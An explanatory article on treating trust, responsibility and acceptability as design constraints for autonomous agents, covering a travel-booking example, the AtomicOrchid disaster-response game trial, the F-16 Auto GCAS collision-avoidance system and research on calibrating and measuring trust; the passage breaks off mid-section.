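# Trust, responsibility and acceptability as design constraints for autonomous agents working with people

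## What does it mean to treat trust, responsibility and acceptability as design constraints?

An autonomous agent is software or a robot that chooses and carries out actions towards a goal without a person telling it each step. Examples include programs that trade shares, cars that park themselves and language models that write and run code. Most work with people, who set the agents' goals, supply information the agents cannot get, take over when they fail and are affected by the results. Designing how people and agents work together involves computer science, human factors (the study of how people operate machines), philosophy and law.

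In 2014 the computer scientist Nicholas Jennings and colleagues called such mixed groups human-agent collectives. The people and agents in a collective team up for a task, pass control back and forth while they work, and disband afterwards. A group of drones might photograph a disaster area on their own, then call in a responder for a manoeuvre in a tight space. Most research on agent teams at the time dealt with algorithms for deciding which agents should team up and what each should do. Jennings and colleagues claimed that relations between users and autonomous software would depend as much on responsibility, trust and social acceptability as on planning and coordination algorithms.

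They raised questions alongside the claim but did not answer them. When do users need to be in control, and when should software override them? Who or what is responsible for an outcome that people and agents produce together? Would people give an agent as much freedom as they give a trained professional, and would they tolerate its mistakes while it learned?

In *Trustworthy Human-AI Partnerships* (2021), Ramchurn, Stein and Jennings, two of whom co-wrote the 2014 paper, said that its framework ignored the ethical and regulatory issues raised by reducing people's autonomy and tracking their activity. They added that it did not explicitly address how a collective copes when a person or a machine fails. They also criticised AI projects for still tending to put efficiency ahead of resilience or acceptance, producing systems that suit the laboratory and may never reach real use. This criticism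 restates the 2014 claim in practical terms, but they offered it as an observation about their field and did not count the projects.

### An older version of the problem

The idea predates the collectives. In *How might people interact with agents*, written at Apple, Donald Norman (1994) expected the main difficulties with agents to be social. He held that making agents acceptable takes both technical work, to build a computational structure that guarantees everything is under control, and social work, to reassure the user that it is.

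Norman's 1997 text of the essay gives concrete conditions for reassuring people. They should be able to find out what an agent has done for them, and their private matters should stay private. The agent should take no expensive or unwanted action without explicit permission, and its user should always be able to trace the sequence of acts and undo any that were unwarranted. Each condition needs machinery, such as a log, a permission check or a way to reverse a transaction, so the social half cannot be left to the people who write the on-screen messages.

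Norman thought people's wariness was reasonable. Large automated systems had a poor record, and Norman would not have boarded a pilotless airliner even though airliners could already take off, navigate and fly automatically. People took decades to accept automatic chokes and transmissions in cars. Norman also predicted, without data, that people would at first want to know every action an agent took, would find full reports annoying once they trusted it, and would still want the reports to exist, much as they like to be able to check a bank statement that rarely contains an error.

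In a 2004 chapter on making agents acceptable to people, Jeffrey Bradshaw and colleagues proposed limiting an agent's autonomy with explicit policies that software enforces and people can adjust.

### The terms, applied to one booking

Several terms in this debate have similar meanings, and a single example helps to distinguish them. Suppose Ines works for a small firm and has to be in Lisbon for a meeting on Thursday morning. She uses a software travel agent that searches fares, holds seats, pays with the firm's card and rebooks when a flight changes.

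It counts as an *agent* because it picks a flight and buys it, whereas a price-comparison site would only show her a list. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define an AI agent as a compound software system that includes at least one AI model and takes actions in an environment. Its autonomy is the extent to which its makers designed it to operate without the user's involvement. They treat autonomy as separate from capability. A program with only a calculator can run all day unsupervised, while a far more capable one may have to consult its user before every step. This separation matters for the 2014 claim because designers would have no choice to make about autonomy if it simply rose with capability.

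*Flexible autonomy* means that the amount an agent may do without asking can change during use. Alan, Costanza and colleagues (2015), in *Tariff Agent*, built it into a household program that chose electricity tariffs, with three settings. Carried over to Ines, they look like this:

- Suggestion only: the agent texts her a flight and buys it if she replies yes.
- Act and report: it buys the flight and texts her that it has done so.
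- Act silently: it buys the flight and sends nothing.

Scales of automation are much older than this. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them from Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for remotely operating undersea vehicles, through the levels of driving automation, to the five levels of Feng and colleagues, where the user's role ranges from operator through collaborator, consultant and approver to observer. These scales describe how autonomous a system is, and flexible autonomy lets Ines change that level, perhaps to "act and report" for a routine trip and back to "suggestion only" for Lisbon. Even the cautious end of a scale can carry risk. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of definitions, lists over-reliance as a risk already at Level 1.

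*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) gives the most useful definition of *trust*, the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Ines trusts the agent if she expects it to get her to Lisbon on time, even though she cannot check every fare and would miss the meeting if it went wrong. *Reliance* is what she does, such as letting the agent pay while she does other work.

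Whether people trust an agent often doesn't match whether they use it. Lee and See adopt a sequence from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour only as far as circumstances allow. Ines may trust the agent but still phone the airline because that is quicker than setting the agent up. She may also distrust it but use it anyway when she has no time to do the job herself. Asking people whether they trust an agent is therefore not enough to find out whether they will use it.

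Suppose an agent books Ines's trip for the wrong Thursday. *Responsibility* belongs to whoever the error is rightly attributed to, which is Ines if she typed the wrong date and the developer if the software misread the right one. *Accountability* is the duty to answer for the error, and it may fall on Ines in either case, since her manager will ask her why she missed the meeting. *Liability* is the legal duty to pay, and the firm may owe the fare whatever the manager concludes. The three can therefore fall on different parties. Ramchurn and colleagues warn that where people and machines take turns in a chain of decisions, sorting out liability is hard both legally and computationally unless the system has tracked the data and decisions along the way. Their definition of a trustworthy partnership also requires that the machines "can be held accountable for their actions", which goes beyond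 the ordinary meaning of the words. A booking program can't lose a job or pay compensation, so it is hard to see what holding it accountable could mean beyond keeping a good record of what it did.

*Acceptance* means that people use a system or put up with it, while *acceptability* is a judgement that the system is fit to be used. Taebi (2016), in *Bridging the Gap between Social Acceptance and Ethical Acceptability*, makes this distinction for new technologies in general and counts mere tolerance as acceptance. *Telemedicine in nursing homes*, a study of remote medical consultations, adds that neither one guarantees the other. Everybody in Ines's office might use the agent even though it reads colleagues' private calendars to guess when they are free, which would make it accepted but not acceptable. A version that asks for consent first might be acceptable, yet nobody might use it. People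 who don't use the agent can also judge its acceptability, such as the staff of a hotel where it holds rooms and then drops them by the dozen.

Transport researchers use "acceptability" and "acceptance" in a different sense. *Towards defining a unified concept for the acceptability*, which deals with devices that help drivers keep to the speed limit, uses "acceptability" for people's attitude before a device is introduced and "acceptance" for their attitude afterwards. A high "acceptability" score in that literature is a survey result, not a moral judgement.

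### Constraint and objective

An objective is something to have more of, while a constraint is a condition that a solution must meet before it is compared with others. The economist Herbert Simon made this distinction when he defined rational behaviour as behaviour suited to reaching given goals within the limits imposed by given conditions and constraints. The textbook example is the diet problem, which is to find the cheapest combination of foods that meets a set of nutritional requirements. In the version in the NEOS Guide's *The Diet Problem*, calories must lie between 2,000 and 2,250, so a 1,500-calorie diet is not a solution, however cheap it is.

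For agents, the rule is to choose the plan of highest value among those that people will carry out, can supervise and can answer for. In symbols, this means maximising V(p) over the plans p for which W(p), S(p) and R(p) all hold. V is the value of a plan if everyone goes along with it, W stands for willingness, S for supervision and R for responsibility.

Suppose the agent finds three ways of getting Ines to Lisbon, with the saving measured against what she would have paid by herself.

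| Plan | Saving | Will she take it? | Can she stop it in time? | Can someone answer for it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Night: rebook silently as fares move until dawn; ends with a 4.50 departure and two changes | £90 | No | No | Yes |
| Package: a fare charged to a client's travel account, cancellable for a day | £60 | Yes | Yes | No, nobody at the firm has authority over that account |
| Direct: hold a direct flight, text Ines, pay after two hours unless she cancels | £40 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

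A planner that ranks plans by saving picks the night plan. Ines wakes up, sees the departure time and books her own flight, so the £90 is never saved. The package would work smoothly at first, but the client would object on seeing the bill. That leaves only the direct flight, which saves less than half as much as the night plan promised.

The cost of a constraint can be calculated. In a linear program such as the diet problem, each constraint has a dual variable, a number that the NEOS Guide describes as in some sense the cost of having that constraint. With three separate plans, we can find the cost of a condition by removing it and choosing again. All three conditions together cost the firm £50, the gap between £90 and £40. Dropping responsibility alone would bring back the package, so that condition costs £20. Dropping either willingness or supervision alone changes nothing, because the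 night plan fails both. A team that works for months on users' willingness may therefore see no benefit if a second condition rules out the same plan.

Whether a plan meets the conditions also depends on the design. The direct plan passes the supervision test because someone added a two-hour hold before payment, and the same flight at the same price would fail without it.

A planner could instead weigh these matters as part of its objective, which is often reasonable for willingness. If there is one chance in five that Ines accepts the night flight, its expected saving is £18, compared with £38 for the direct flight, which she has a 95 per cent chance of accepting. At even odds, the night flight's expected saving rises to £45, making it the better choice. If a refusal only wastes a search, the gamble may be fine. Supervision could be weighed the same way if the designer knew how often the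 agent errs and how much harm an uncaught error does, but this is rarely known in advance for a new system. Responsibility does not fit this approach, because if nobody had the authority to charge the client's account, a bigger saving does not provide it. The case for constraints is therefore strongest for responsibility and weakest for willingness, where a threshold is mostly a convenient simplification.

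Treating trust as a constraint is also a stronger reading than the 2014 wording requires. Saying that trust matters "as much as" algorithms is a claim about relative importance. A constraint implies that an agent people do not trust is unusable, and a single agent that people use heavily but do not trust would count against that. *How to Weigh Values in Value Sensitive Design*, which uses smart electricity meters as its case, reports the view that leaving people's values out of a design can lead to controversy and eventually make the project fail, but acknowledges that including them does not ensure acceptance.

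### Two outcomes that can pull apart

Whether the claim is right depends on how adoption and oversight change when designers attend to these conditions or neglect them. Adoption means people start using an agent and keep using it. Oversight means a person monitors the agent and can stop or correct it.

Lee and See give examples of too little trust and too much. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers, and the mills lost part of the benefit. Human-factors researchers call this disuse. On the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, an automated navigation system malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. This is misuse, which means relying on automation when that reliance isn't justified. More trust would have helped the mills but not the ship, whose crew already trusted the automation too much.

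The conflict arises from the purpose of trust, which in Lee and See's account "supplants supervision when direct observation becomes impractical". The most widely used definition they cite, from Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, describes trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party whether or not one can monitor or control that party. So the same trust that leads Ines to hand over her bookings also lets her stop reading the confirmations.

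This can happen even if she is not careless. Suppose the agent gets one booking in fifty wrong and a proper check takes two minutes. Catching one error then takes her 100 minutes of checking on average, and if a wrong booking usually means half an hour on the phone, she is right to stop checking. Her firm would give the errors more weight, because it pays for the wasted ticket and may lose the client in Lisbon. An agent can therefore satisfy its users even when they have stopped providing the oversight their employer relies on.

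Adoption and oversight need not always conflict. If Ines's trust is calibrated, meaning that it matches how reliable the agent is on the task at hand, she can leave ordinary fares alone and look closely at trips with a visa or a tight connection. She may then both use the agent more and catch more of its errors. Developers have often chosen a blunter solution and kept a person in charge of each decision that matters. Ramchurn and colleagues mention voice assistants that ask for confirmation before they buy anything. Confirmation lets users stop a purchase, but it removes some of the convenience they wanted from the assistant, and it protects them only if they read what they are confirming.

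## What happens when people can refuse the best plan?

Ines's travel agent did not save her £90 because she would not take the flight. Two real systems were also limited by what people would accept. One was a planning agent that directed players in an outdoor disaster-response game, where anyone could turn down a task. The other takes control of an F-16 fighter shortly before it would hit the ground, and its designers knew that pilots could switch it off.

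### The planning problem in AtomicOrchid

*Human-Agent Collaboration for Disaster Response* (Ramchurn, Wu and colleagues, 2016) describes AtomicOrchid, a game that people play outdoors with smartphones. In the game, a satellite carrying radioactive fuel has crashed in a suburb, and the wind is spreading a radioactive cloud. Eight players act as first responders: two medics, two fire-fighters, two soldiers and two transporters. They have to carry targets to safety before the cloud covers the area, and each kind of target needs a particular pair of responders. For example, a casualty needs a medic and a fire-fighter, and an animal needs a medic and a transporter. In the thickest part of the cloud, a player loses two of their 100 health points every second and "dies" in under a minute. Players see only the radiation reading where they stand, while a human commander at headquarters sees the whole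 cloud.

The planning agent cannot compute the best plan exactly, because even eight responders and 17 tasks on a 50-by-55 grid give more than 10^400 possible states. Instead, it chooses teams for tasks, then finds each person a route that limits their exposure to radiation. To value a team for a task, it simulates the team doing the task many times and averages the results. Each run counts the reward earned during the task plus a discounted estimate of what the responders could still achieve afterwards, so a quick rescue scores badly if it strands a medic in the cloud.

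Write v(C, t) for the value of sending team C to task t, and let x(C, t) be 1 if the plan includes that pairing and 0 if it does not. The agent then has to maximise the sum of x(C, t) · v(C, t) over all teams and tasks, subject to two conditions:

- each task gets at most one team;
- each person gets at most one task.

Off-the-shelf software solves problems of this form efficiently. When a player taps "reject" on task t, the agent adds the condition x(C, t) = 0 for every team C that includes that player, then solves the problem again. The agent can also accommodate softer preferences by adjusting weights, for example by raising the weight of teams that contain two people who like working together.

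A small example with invented values shows what a refusal does. Ana and Ben are medics, Cal is a fire-fighter and Dee is a transporter. They have to rescue one casualty and one animal.

| Medic | Value of rescuing the casualty with Cal | Value of rescuing the animal with Dee |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10 | 6 |
| Ben | 7 | 8 |

The best plan sends Ana to the casualty and Ben to the animal, for a total of 18 points. If Ana refuses the casualty, the best remaining plan swaps the medics and totals 13. Her refusal lowers the total by five points and also sends Ben, who refused nothing, to a different place with a different partner.

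A refusal can never improve the plan by the planner's calculations, because it only removes options. In the field, it can help if the planner's estimated values were wrong or if people would have ignored the original plan anyway. Those values were certain to be inaccurate in one respect, because Ramchurn and colleagues simplified the simulations by assuming that nobody would refuse a task. The agent could respond to a refusal but did not predict it, whereas some other planners include an estimate of people's trust from the start.

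### Three sessions on a campus

The trial had 24 participants, mostly students, who received £15 each. They played in three groups of eight for 30 minutes, on a 400-by-400-metre stretch of campus with a lake, buildings and roads. One group had no planning agent and took orders from the commander by text message. The other two had the agent, and a commander could watch its assignments and step in by message. Every session had 16 targets (one passage of the paper gives 20) in the same positions, and the cloud moved the same way.

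| | Session A, no agent | Session B, agent | Session C, agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets rescued | 8 | 12 | 11 |
| Average health at the end | 40 | 91 | 72 |
| Lowest health at the end | 0 | 64 | 41 |

The commander in session A, who had no agent, had little influence. Players mentioned only 15 of the commander's 43 task orders in conversation, and two orders led to a completed task. Players rescued the other six targets on their own initiative. In the two sessions with the agent, players received a total of 52 assignments. They accepted 24, of which they completed 15, and refused 11. They didn't respond to the other 17 or didn't agree on a response, but still completed six of them. The commanders in these sessions used most of their messages to steer people around the cloud, and overrode the agent five times.

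Three sessions are too few to show how large the agent's benefit was, even though the result looks clearly in its favour. If the agent had made no difference, the session without it would still have come last one time in three. A different member of the research team played the commander in each session, so the commanders were neither emergency professionals nor outsiders to the project. Ramchurn and colleagues chose not to aim for statistical significance, arguing that a few closely observed trials give more insight into how people deal with an agent. The design suits that purpose well because the researchers recorded what players did with every assignment.

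The commander and the agent also sent their orders in different formats, which complicates the comparison. The commander's arrived as free text in a channel that everyone shared. The agent's arrived on a separate screen that named one partner and one target, with buttons to accept or reject. The difference in completed tasks, 2 from the commander's 43 orders and 21 from the agent's 52, therefore reflects the format of the message as well as the quality of the plan. Ramchurn and colleagues credit the simple format with much of the difference.

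Before the trial, the researchers ran the planning algorithm on simulated responders and compared it with two simpler methods that used the same route-finder.

| Method | Tasks completed | Responders alive at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Each responder takes the nearest task they can do | 41% | 0% |
| Coordinated teams, no look-ahead | 65% | 25% |
| Coordinated teams with look-ahead | 71% | 100% |

Looking ahead raised survival from a quarter of the responders to all of them, even when no person had to accept the plan. This probably also explains, at least in part, why players were in better health in sessions B and C. The AtomicOrchid results are therefore as much evidence for good planning as for letting people refuse. The researchers would have needed a session with the same agent and no reject button to separate the two effects. They believe players would have ignored the plan in such a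 session, which is plausible, but they did not test it.

### What the players refused

All 11 refusals came when an assignment would have split an existing team or paired people who were far apart. Suggested teammates were on average 12 metres apart in accepted assignments and 86 metres apart in refused ones. After nine of the refusals, the next assignment suited the player's current team, and in the other two cases the player got a suitable assignment after refusing a second time.

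Fischer, Greenhalgh and colleagues, in *In-the-loop or on-the-loop?* (2017), reanalysed the video and logs of the two agent sessions, sorting the assignments by what people had to do. Pairs complied 91 per cent of the time when the agent gave them another task together just after they had finished one. Compliance fell to 50 per cent when the new task meant changing partners, and to 22 per cent when it interrupted a task already under way. Ten of the 11 refusals were responses to such interruptions. Distance, a new partner and an interruption usually came together, so the data cannot show which factor people minded most.

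One exchange in the field shows why players minded being reassigned. Two players were walking to a target when one of them received a new task with somebody else, and six seconds later another with a third person. His partner asked whether "they" knew that the pair were already on a task. The two argued, then the first player set off towards his new teammate and the other, who had no assignment, followed him. Another pair agreed to ignore the agent after it tried to interrupt them. Fischer and colleagues call the time and goodwill lost in this way the social cost of re-forming teams, which the planner's objective did not include.

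Including such a penalty would not be hard in principle. Suppose that in the earlier example Ana was already working with Dee, and Ben with Cal. The 18-point plan splits both pairs, while the 13-point plan keeps them together. If the planner deducted three points for every pair it split, the first plan would be worth 12, and the agent would propose the second without anyone having to refuse. It is harder to know whether the right deduction is one point, three or ten.

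A reject button supplies some of that information, but only when people press it. Of 17 assignments that would have teamed players with someone distant, they carried out one, rejected 11, and left five undone without pressing the button, so those five gave the planner no new constraint. Players also could not see how their refusals affected others. As with Ben in the example, one player's tap could change the tasks of people on the far side of the lake, who did not know why their orders kept changing. Fischer and colleagues suggest showing players how a refusal would affect everyone else before they make it.

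Refusing the agent's plan had mixed results. One commander sent players to a target that the agent had ruled out because the cloud would get there first. The agent had underestimated how fast the players could run, and they rescued the target. In a later version of the game, a commander called the agent's opening plan stupid and replaced the targets in three of its four assignments with the ones nearest the cloud. The players rescued one of the three targets, and two players died.

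That later version gave the commander the final say over refusals. The agent's assignments went first to the commander, who could approve or change them, and a player's "reject" became a request that the commander could turn down. Over two sessions, players accepted 77 per cent of the assignments they received, up from 47 per cent, and completed 72 per cent, up from 42 per cent. The statistical test treats every assignment as independent, although the same few people handled dozens of them. The screens had also improved, which could explain part of the gain. Still, players refused only one assignment in the field.

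The share of targets rescued hardly changed, at 70 per cent against 72 per cent before. This may be partly because some refusals had shifted from the players to the commanders, who changed 11 of the agent's 45 proposals before any player saw them. The acceptance rate therefore left out plans that somebody had already turned down. Anyone who measures an agent by how often people accept its plans should also check who filtered the plans first and whether the work itself went better.

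### A system that waits until the last moment

AtomicOrchid could ask for a second opinion because a refusal took up only a few seconds. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) does not have that time. It is meant to prevent controlled flight into terrain, in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground, often because they are disoriented or have blacked out under high acceleration. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* attributes 75 per cent of F-16 fatalities to such crashes. One of them, in 2001, killed Major Aaron George, a test pilot, and the photographer flying with him. According to Air Force Reserve Command, their jet did not have Auto GCAS, which George's squadron later tested.

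Earlier systems only warned the pilot. A warning is useless to an unconscious pilot, and even an alert one may misread it or respond with the wrong manoeuvre. False alarms also reduce a pilot's trust in later warnings. Auto GCAS acts by itself: it rolls the wings level, pulls up at five times the force of gravity and returns control once the danger has passed.

Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, list the requirements that guided its design, in order of priority:

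1. Do no harm to the pilot or the aircraft.
2. Do not impede the pilot's mission.
3. Avoid collision with the ground.

Fighter pilots fly low on purpose, and a cautious system would keep pulling them up when nothing was wrong. Engineers call these nuisance activations. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* ranks preventing them above recovering the aircraft, so preventing them takes priority when the two conflict. The system's purpose, avoiding the ground, comes last. In the terms of the previous section, it is the objective the system pursues within the constraints of doing no harm and staying out of the pilot's way.

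The ranking makes sense because pilots can turn the system off. Its designers aimed to prevent up to 98 per cent of the kinds of crash that had happened in the past. A more cautious version that prevented all of them whenever it was on, but annoyed pilots, would save fewer people than the actual system if pilots had switched it off on more than 2 per cent of the flights that were heading for the ground. *Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels* (Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues, 2022) reports that one pilot expected pilots to turn such a system off after a single mistake. This is one person's opinion, but it would have been risky for the designers to wait and see whether it was right.

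They therefore needed to know how late a rescue must come for pilots not to see it as interference. In flight tests, pilots flew towards terrain under various conditions and pulled up when they reached the limit of their comfort. They then rated their anxiety at that moment, so the engineers could tell whether they had pulled up earlier or later than intended. Previous attempts to define a nuisance had used height above the ground. Time is a better measure, because a jet flying level at a few hundred feet may be in no danger, while one diving from several thousand feet may have only seconds left.

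The tests produced what the engineers call a nuisance budget, which is how long before the last possible moment to pull up and clear the ground pilots stop considering a takeover a nuisance. According to Koltai, Ho and colleagues, in *Influence of Cultural, Organizational, and Automation Capability on Human Automation Trust* (2014), the designers set it at 1.5 seconds. Pilots said the system never stepped in sooner than they would have acted themselves. Anyone still heading for the ground at that point has almost certainly lost track of the situation, so the system seldom takes control from a pilot who wants to keep it.

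Waiting must add some risk, since a later trigger leaves less room for error in the terrain map or the predicted flight path. Lyons and colleagues do not break down the crashes that the system would miss, so it is unclear how many an earlier trigger would prevent.

### What the pilots thought

Lyons, Koltai and their colleagues surveyed and interviewed 15 experimental test pilots who had flown with the system. The pilots' trust depended most on the system's lack of false alarms. They also trusted it more because they had seen it work repeatedly in tests and because it used the pull-up they had been trained to fly. Most said they would be comfortable with level 7 on Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale, where the computer does the whole job and then tells the person what it did. People in their profession value self-reliance, so their willingness to accept this much automation suggests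 that they objected more to pointless interventions than to losing control itself.

Several pilots, however, thought the system would be good for their colleagues but unnecessary for themselves, an attitude that could lead them to leave it off. Three of the 15 said that having it would change how they flew, and one reported flying lower more comfortably. As a collision approaches, two arrowheads move towards each other on the pilot's head-up display and meet when the system takes over. They let a pilot see the pull-up coming and make it first, but pilots could also use them to gauge how close to the ground they can fly. The test pilots disagreed about whether the arrowheads should be on by default.

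These people had helped to develop the system, and Koltai and colleagues acknowledge that this may have made them favourable to it. *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* (2017) provides a better test because it reports interviews with operational F-16 pilots, conducted in the first year of a field study. The pilots generally received the system well and trusted it appropriately, kept a healthy scepticism, and tended to attribute its faults to hardware. Activations did not damage its reputation, which the researchers had not expected. However, interviews cannot show how often pilots quietly switched the system off, which would be the most direct test of the design.

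The safety record is good. In testing, which ended in 2010, the system flew 103 flights and made 1,670 automatic pull-ups without a failure, according to Air Combat Command. It entered service in 2014. The latest count is at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s saved, according to Tal Galaor, who heads the Israeli arm of Lockheed Martin, one of the system's developers. NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2 December 2026) reported his figures. Israel is about to fit the system to its own F-16s.

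The figure comes from a company that sells the system, but these cases are easier to judge than most claims of lives saved, because the system acts only when an aircraft is within 1.5 seconds of being unrecoverable and would probably have crashed otherwise. The system was also switched on in every case, which shows that a system designed around the risk of refusal can still do its main job. The count does not prove that pilots would have turned off a more intrusive version, because no air force has fielded one for comparison.

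Decision-makers, as well as pilots, could refuse Auto GCAS. Koltai and colleagues heard that some decision-makers believed that good pilots do not crash, or even that crashes weed out the weak. Combat equipment also tended to get money before safety equipment. Supporters of Auto GCAS responded by presenting it as improving combat capability as well as safety. Pilots said they were more likely to trust a new technology when another pilot presented it than when a manager or engineer did.

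### Bending after a refusal, or avoiding one

The two systems account for human refusal at different stages. AtomicOrchid's agent proposed the plan it calculated to be best and changed it when someone objected. Each objection did little harm because it covered one player and one task, and the player remained available for everything else. A pilot's refusal of Auto GCAS is much broader. The pilot switches the system off, perhaps long before any emergency, and loses its protection in every emergency until somebody turns it back on. The designers therefore had to find out in advance what pilots would reject and keep the system from doing it.

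They could do this because the problem was narrow. The system handles one danger with one manoeuvre, its users share the same training, and a single number captured most of what they would tolerate. The AtomicOrchid team could start to do the same by using its records of who refused what, and at what distance, to set a limit on interruptions. But students playing a game may have different limits from paramedics at a real disaster, and Fischer and colleagues doubt that any planner can model every aspect of a human team. A planning agent that handles many kinds of task will need to let people refuse, even if its designers have measured people's preferences carefully.

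An agent that people rarely refuse also gives its designers little feedback. AtomicOrchid logged every rejected task, but a pilot who finds Auto GCAS slightly irritating and leaves it on produces no such record. In Air University's *performance wing team researches human machine trust*, Lyons describes trying to fill this gap by finding out if and when the system gets in the way of operational pilots and reporting it to the people responsible for improving it.

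## When is trust in an agent well placed, and can an interface make it so?

The test pilots' reasons for trusting Auto GCAS, including its record in tests and its familiar pull-up, fit an older account of trust. From research on trust between people and trust in machines, Lee and See identify three grounds for it:

- *Performance* is what the automation does, including how reliably it has achieved the person's goals so far.
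- *Process* is how it works, and whether its methods suit the situation.
- *Purpose* is why its makers built it, and whether the present use is one they intended.

For Ines's travel agent, performance is its record of getting her to meetings, and process is how it picks flights. Purpose is what its maker designed it to do, which might be to arrange business travel or to steer customers towards airlines that pay commission.

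People use what they know about one of these grounds to guess at the others. After the agent makes a run of good bookings, Ines will probably assume that its method is sound. But trust that rests on a single ground breaks easily. If she knows only the agent's record, one bad booking takes away her only reason to trust it.

People also trust systems for reasons unrelated to how well the systems work. In experiments that Lee and See review, people found websites more credible when they listed a street address, and pilots were more inclined to follow an aid's advice blindly when it included detailed pictures. A designer can therefore raise trust without improving the agent. Lee and See's first recommendation to designers is to "design for appropriate trust not greater trust".

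Besides calibration, they judge whether trust is appropriate by its resolution and specificity. *Resolution* is how much trust changes when capability changes, so someone who trusts a capable agent and an incapable one about equally has poor resolution. *Specificity* is whether trust attaches to a particular function or moment. For example, Ines's trust is specific if she trusts the agent with direct flights but not with visas.

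The psychologists' other common model, from Hoff and Bashir, divides trust by its source. Dispositional trust is a person's general tendency to trust automation, situational trust depends on the task and circumstances, and learned trust comes from experience with the system. Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, give a recent example of situational trust. They had 20 computer science students do five tasks with OpenClaw, an agent that can read files and send messages. Average trust was between 3.80 and 3.95 out of 5 on four of the tasks, but only 3.10 when the agent emailed a professor. Pochampally and colleagues think this was because an email reaches another person and cannot be unsent. The students also rated the email as the least successful result, so its quality may explain some of the drop.

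People who are inclined to trust automation can still supervise it carefully. In one experiment that Lee and See describe, people who scored high on a scale of complacency about automation caught 53.4 per cent of its failures, while low scorers caught 18.7 per cent.

### Measuring trust

Most researchers measure trust with questionnaires, but these do not all measure the same thing. Jian and colleagues' 2000 scale treats trust and distrust as separate factors. The scale that Chancey and colleagues adapted in 2017 follows Lee and See's three bases of trust, which are performance, process and purpose. People's scores on the two scales are only weakly related.

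Questionnaires alone also cannot establish calibration. A trust score of 4 out of 5 and a reliability of 90 per cent have no common unit, so nobody can say whether they match. Researchers instead count people's decisions, such as accepting an agent's output or taking over from it, and check which were right.

Suppose an agent proposes 100 plans, of which 80 are sound and 20 faulty, and a user decides which to accept.

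| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound plans | 76 | 4 | 80 |
| Faulty plans | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| All plans | 91 | 9 | 100 |

Under-reliance is the share of sound plans a user rejects, and over-reliance is the share of faulty plans they accept. If a user rejects 4 of 80 sound plans and accepts 15 of 20 faulty ones, their under-reliance is 5 per cent and their over-reliance is 75 per cent. Neither figure can be worked out from their overall acceptance rate of 91 per cent. Another user could reach the same rate by accepting all 20 faulty plans and rejecting nine sound ones, which is worse than accepting every plan unchecked.

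Overall accuracy is not much more informative. The user in the table decides correctly 81 times, while someone who approved every plan unread would be right 80 times. The user's checking stopped five faulty plans but also blocked four sound ones. Whether that was worthwhile depends on how much harm each kind of error does. It would be worthwhile if a faulty plan lost a client, but not if it only wasted a minute.

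Takeover rates have the same weakness, because a person may take over to fix an error, to change something that was already fine, or because they like doing the job themselves. Self-confidence matters as well as trust. Lee and See describe a study of a navigation aid in which errors reduced drivers' reliance more in a familiar city than in an unfamiliar one.

### What raises trust

Meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, suggest that trust depends most on the agent's own qualities. Pochampally and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by Hancock and colleagues in which features of the system, such as its reliability, predicted trust better than features of the person or the surroundings. *Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, a meta-analysis of 65 articles, similarly divides the causes of trust into the person, the AI and their shared context. *From Trust in Automation to Trust in AI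 in Healthcare*, a 2025 review, notes that people's trust often rises with a system's real trustworthiness but also depends on the risk of the task and on how they think the system works.

Making a system seem human also tends to raise trust. *Talking body* cites a meta-analysis of 78 studies and about 6,000 participants that found a medium-sized positive effect on trust in robots (by convention, about half a standard deviation). Results are less consistent for other systems. *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems*, a 2026 review, found several experiments in which human-like features had no effect on trust or raised it only under certain conditions.

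The newest and largest analyses concern acceptance, not trust alone. *From Tools to Agents* (Li, Lai and Wang, 2025) pooled 287 effects from more than 119,000 people and found that acceptance depended on an AI's capability, role, range of expertise and human-likeness. *Not all AI is created equal* (2025) pooled 440 effects from 76,142 people and found a small average aversion to AI, with a Cohen's d of −0.21. This puts the average response to AI at about the 42nd percentile of the responses it was compared with. The average is a poor guide to any one product, because a new study's result would probably fall anywhere between −1.20 and 0.78 (the prediction interval).

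*The Role of Trust and Attitudes In the Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence* (Samaniego Cho, Hainselin and colleagues, 2026) offers some support for the 2014 claim that trust matters to adoption. Across 40 studies, people's belief that an AI was useful affected their acceptance of it indirectly, through trust and attitudes. However, acceptance here meant what people intended to do rather than their actual behavior.

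A feature that raises trust in good and bad agents alike does not make trust better calibrated. *AI Chatbot Anthropomorphism and Consumer Decision-Making*, a 2026 study, found that people who saw a chatbot as more human relied on it more (a correlation of 0.39) and were more satisfied with their decisions (0.41). But perceived humanness had almost no relation to calibration (0.06), which in this study meant how well people's confidence matched their accuracy. Calibration was more strongly linked to the quality of decisions (0.34) than reliance was (0.22). A company that measured only satisfaction would have good reason to make its chatbot seem more human, and would not notice that its customers' judgement had stayed the same.

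### Six tasks for a daily assistant

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested whether taking part in an agent's work helps people learn when to trust it. The study recruited 248 people online. Its agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI language model that was already old by then. The agent first wrote a numbered plan, then turned each main step into one action, such as a payment at a simulated bank.

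Everyone did the same six tasks in random order. The agent's plan was sound in three and flawed in the other three. The researchers divided people into four groups. One watched the agent plan and act by itself. Another could edit, add, delete or split steps in the plan, and a third could approve each action, give feedback on it or replace it. The last group could do all of these things. After each stage, people said whether they trusted the agent's plan or actions to give a correct outcome. He and colleagues counted trust in a plan as calibrated if the person trusted a plan that the researchers had graded 5 out of 5, or distrusted one with a lower grade.

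These scores also reveal how many people trusted each plan. The results below are for the 63 people who could not intervene.

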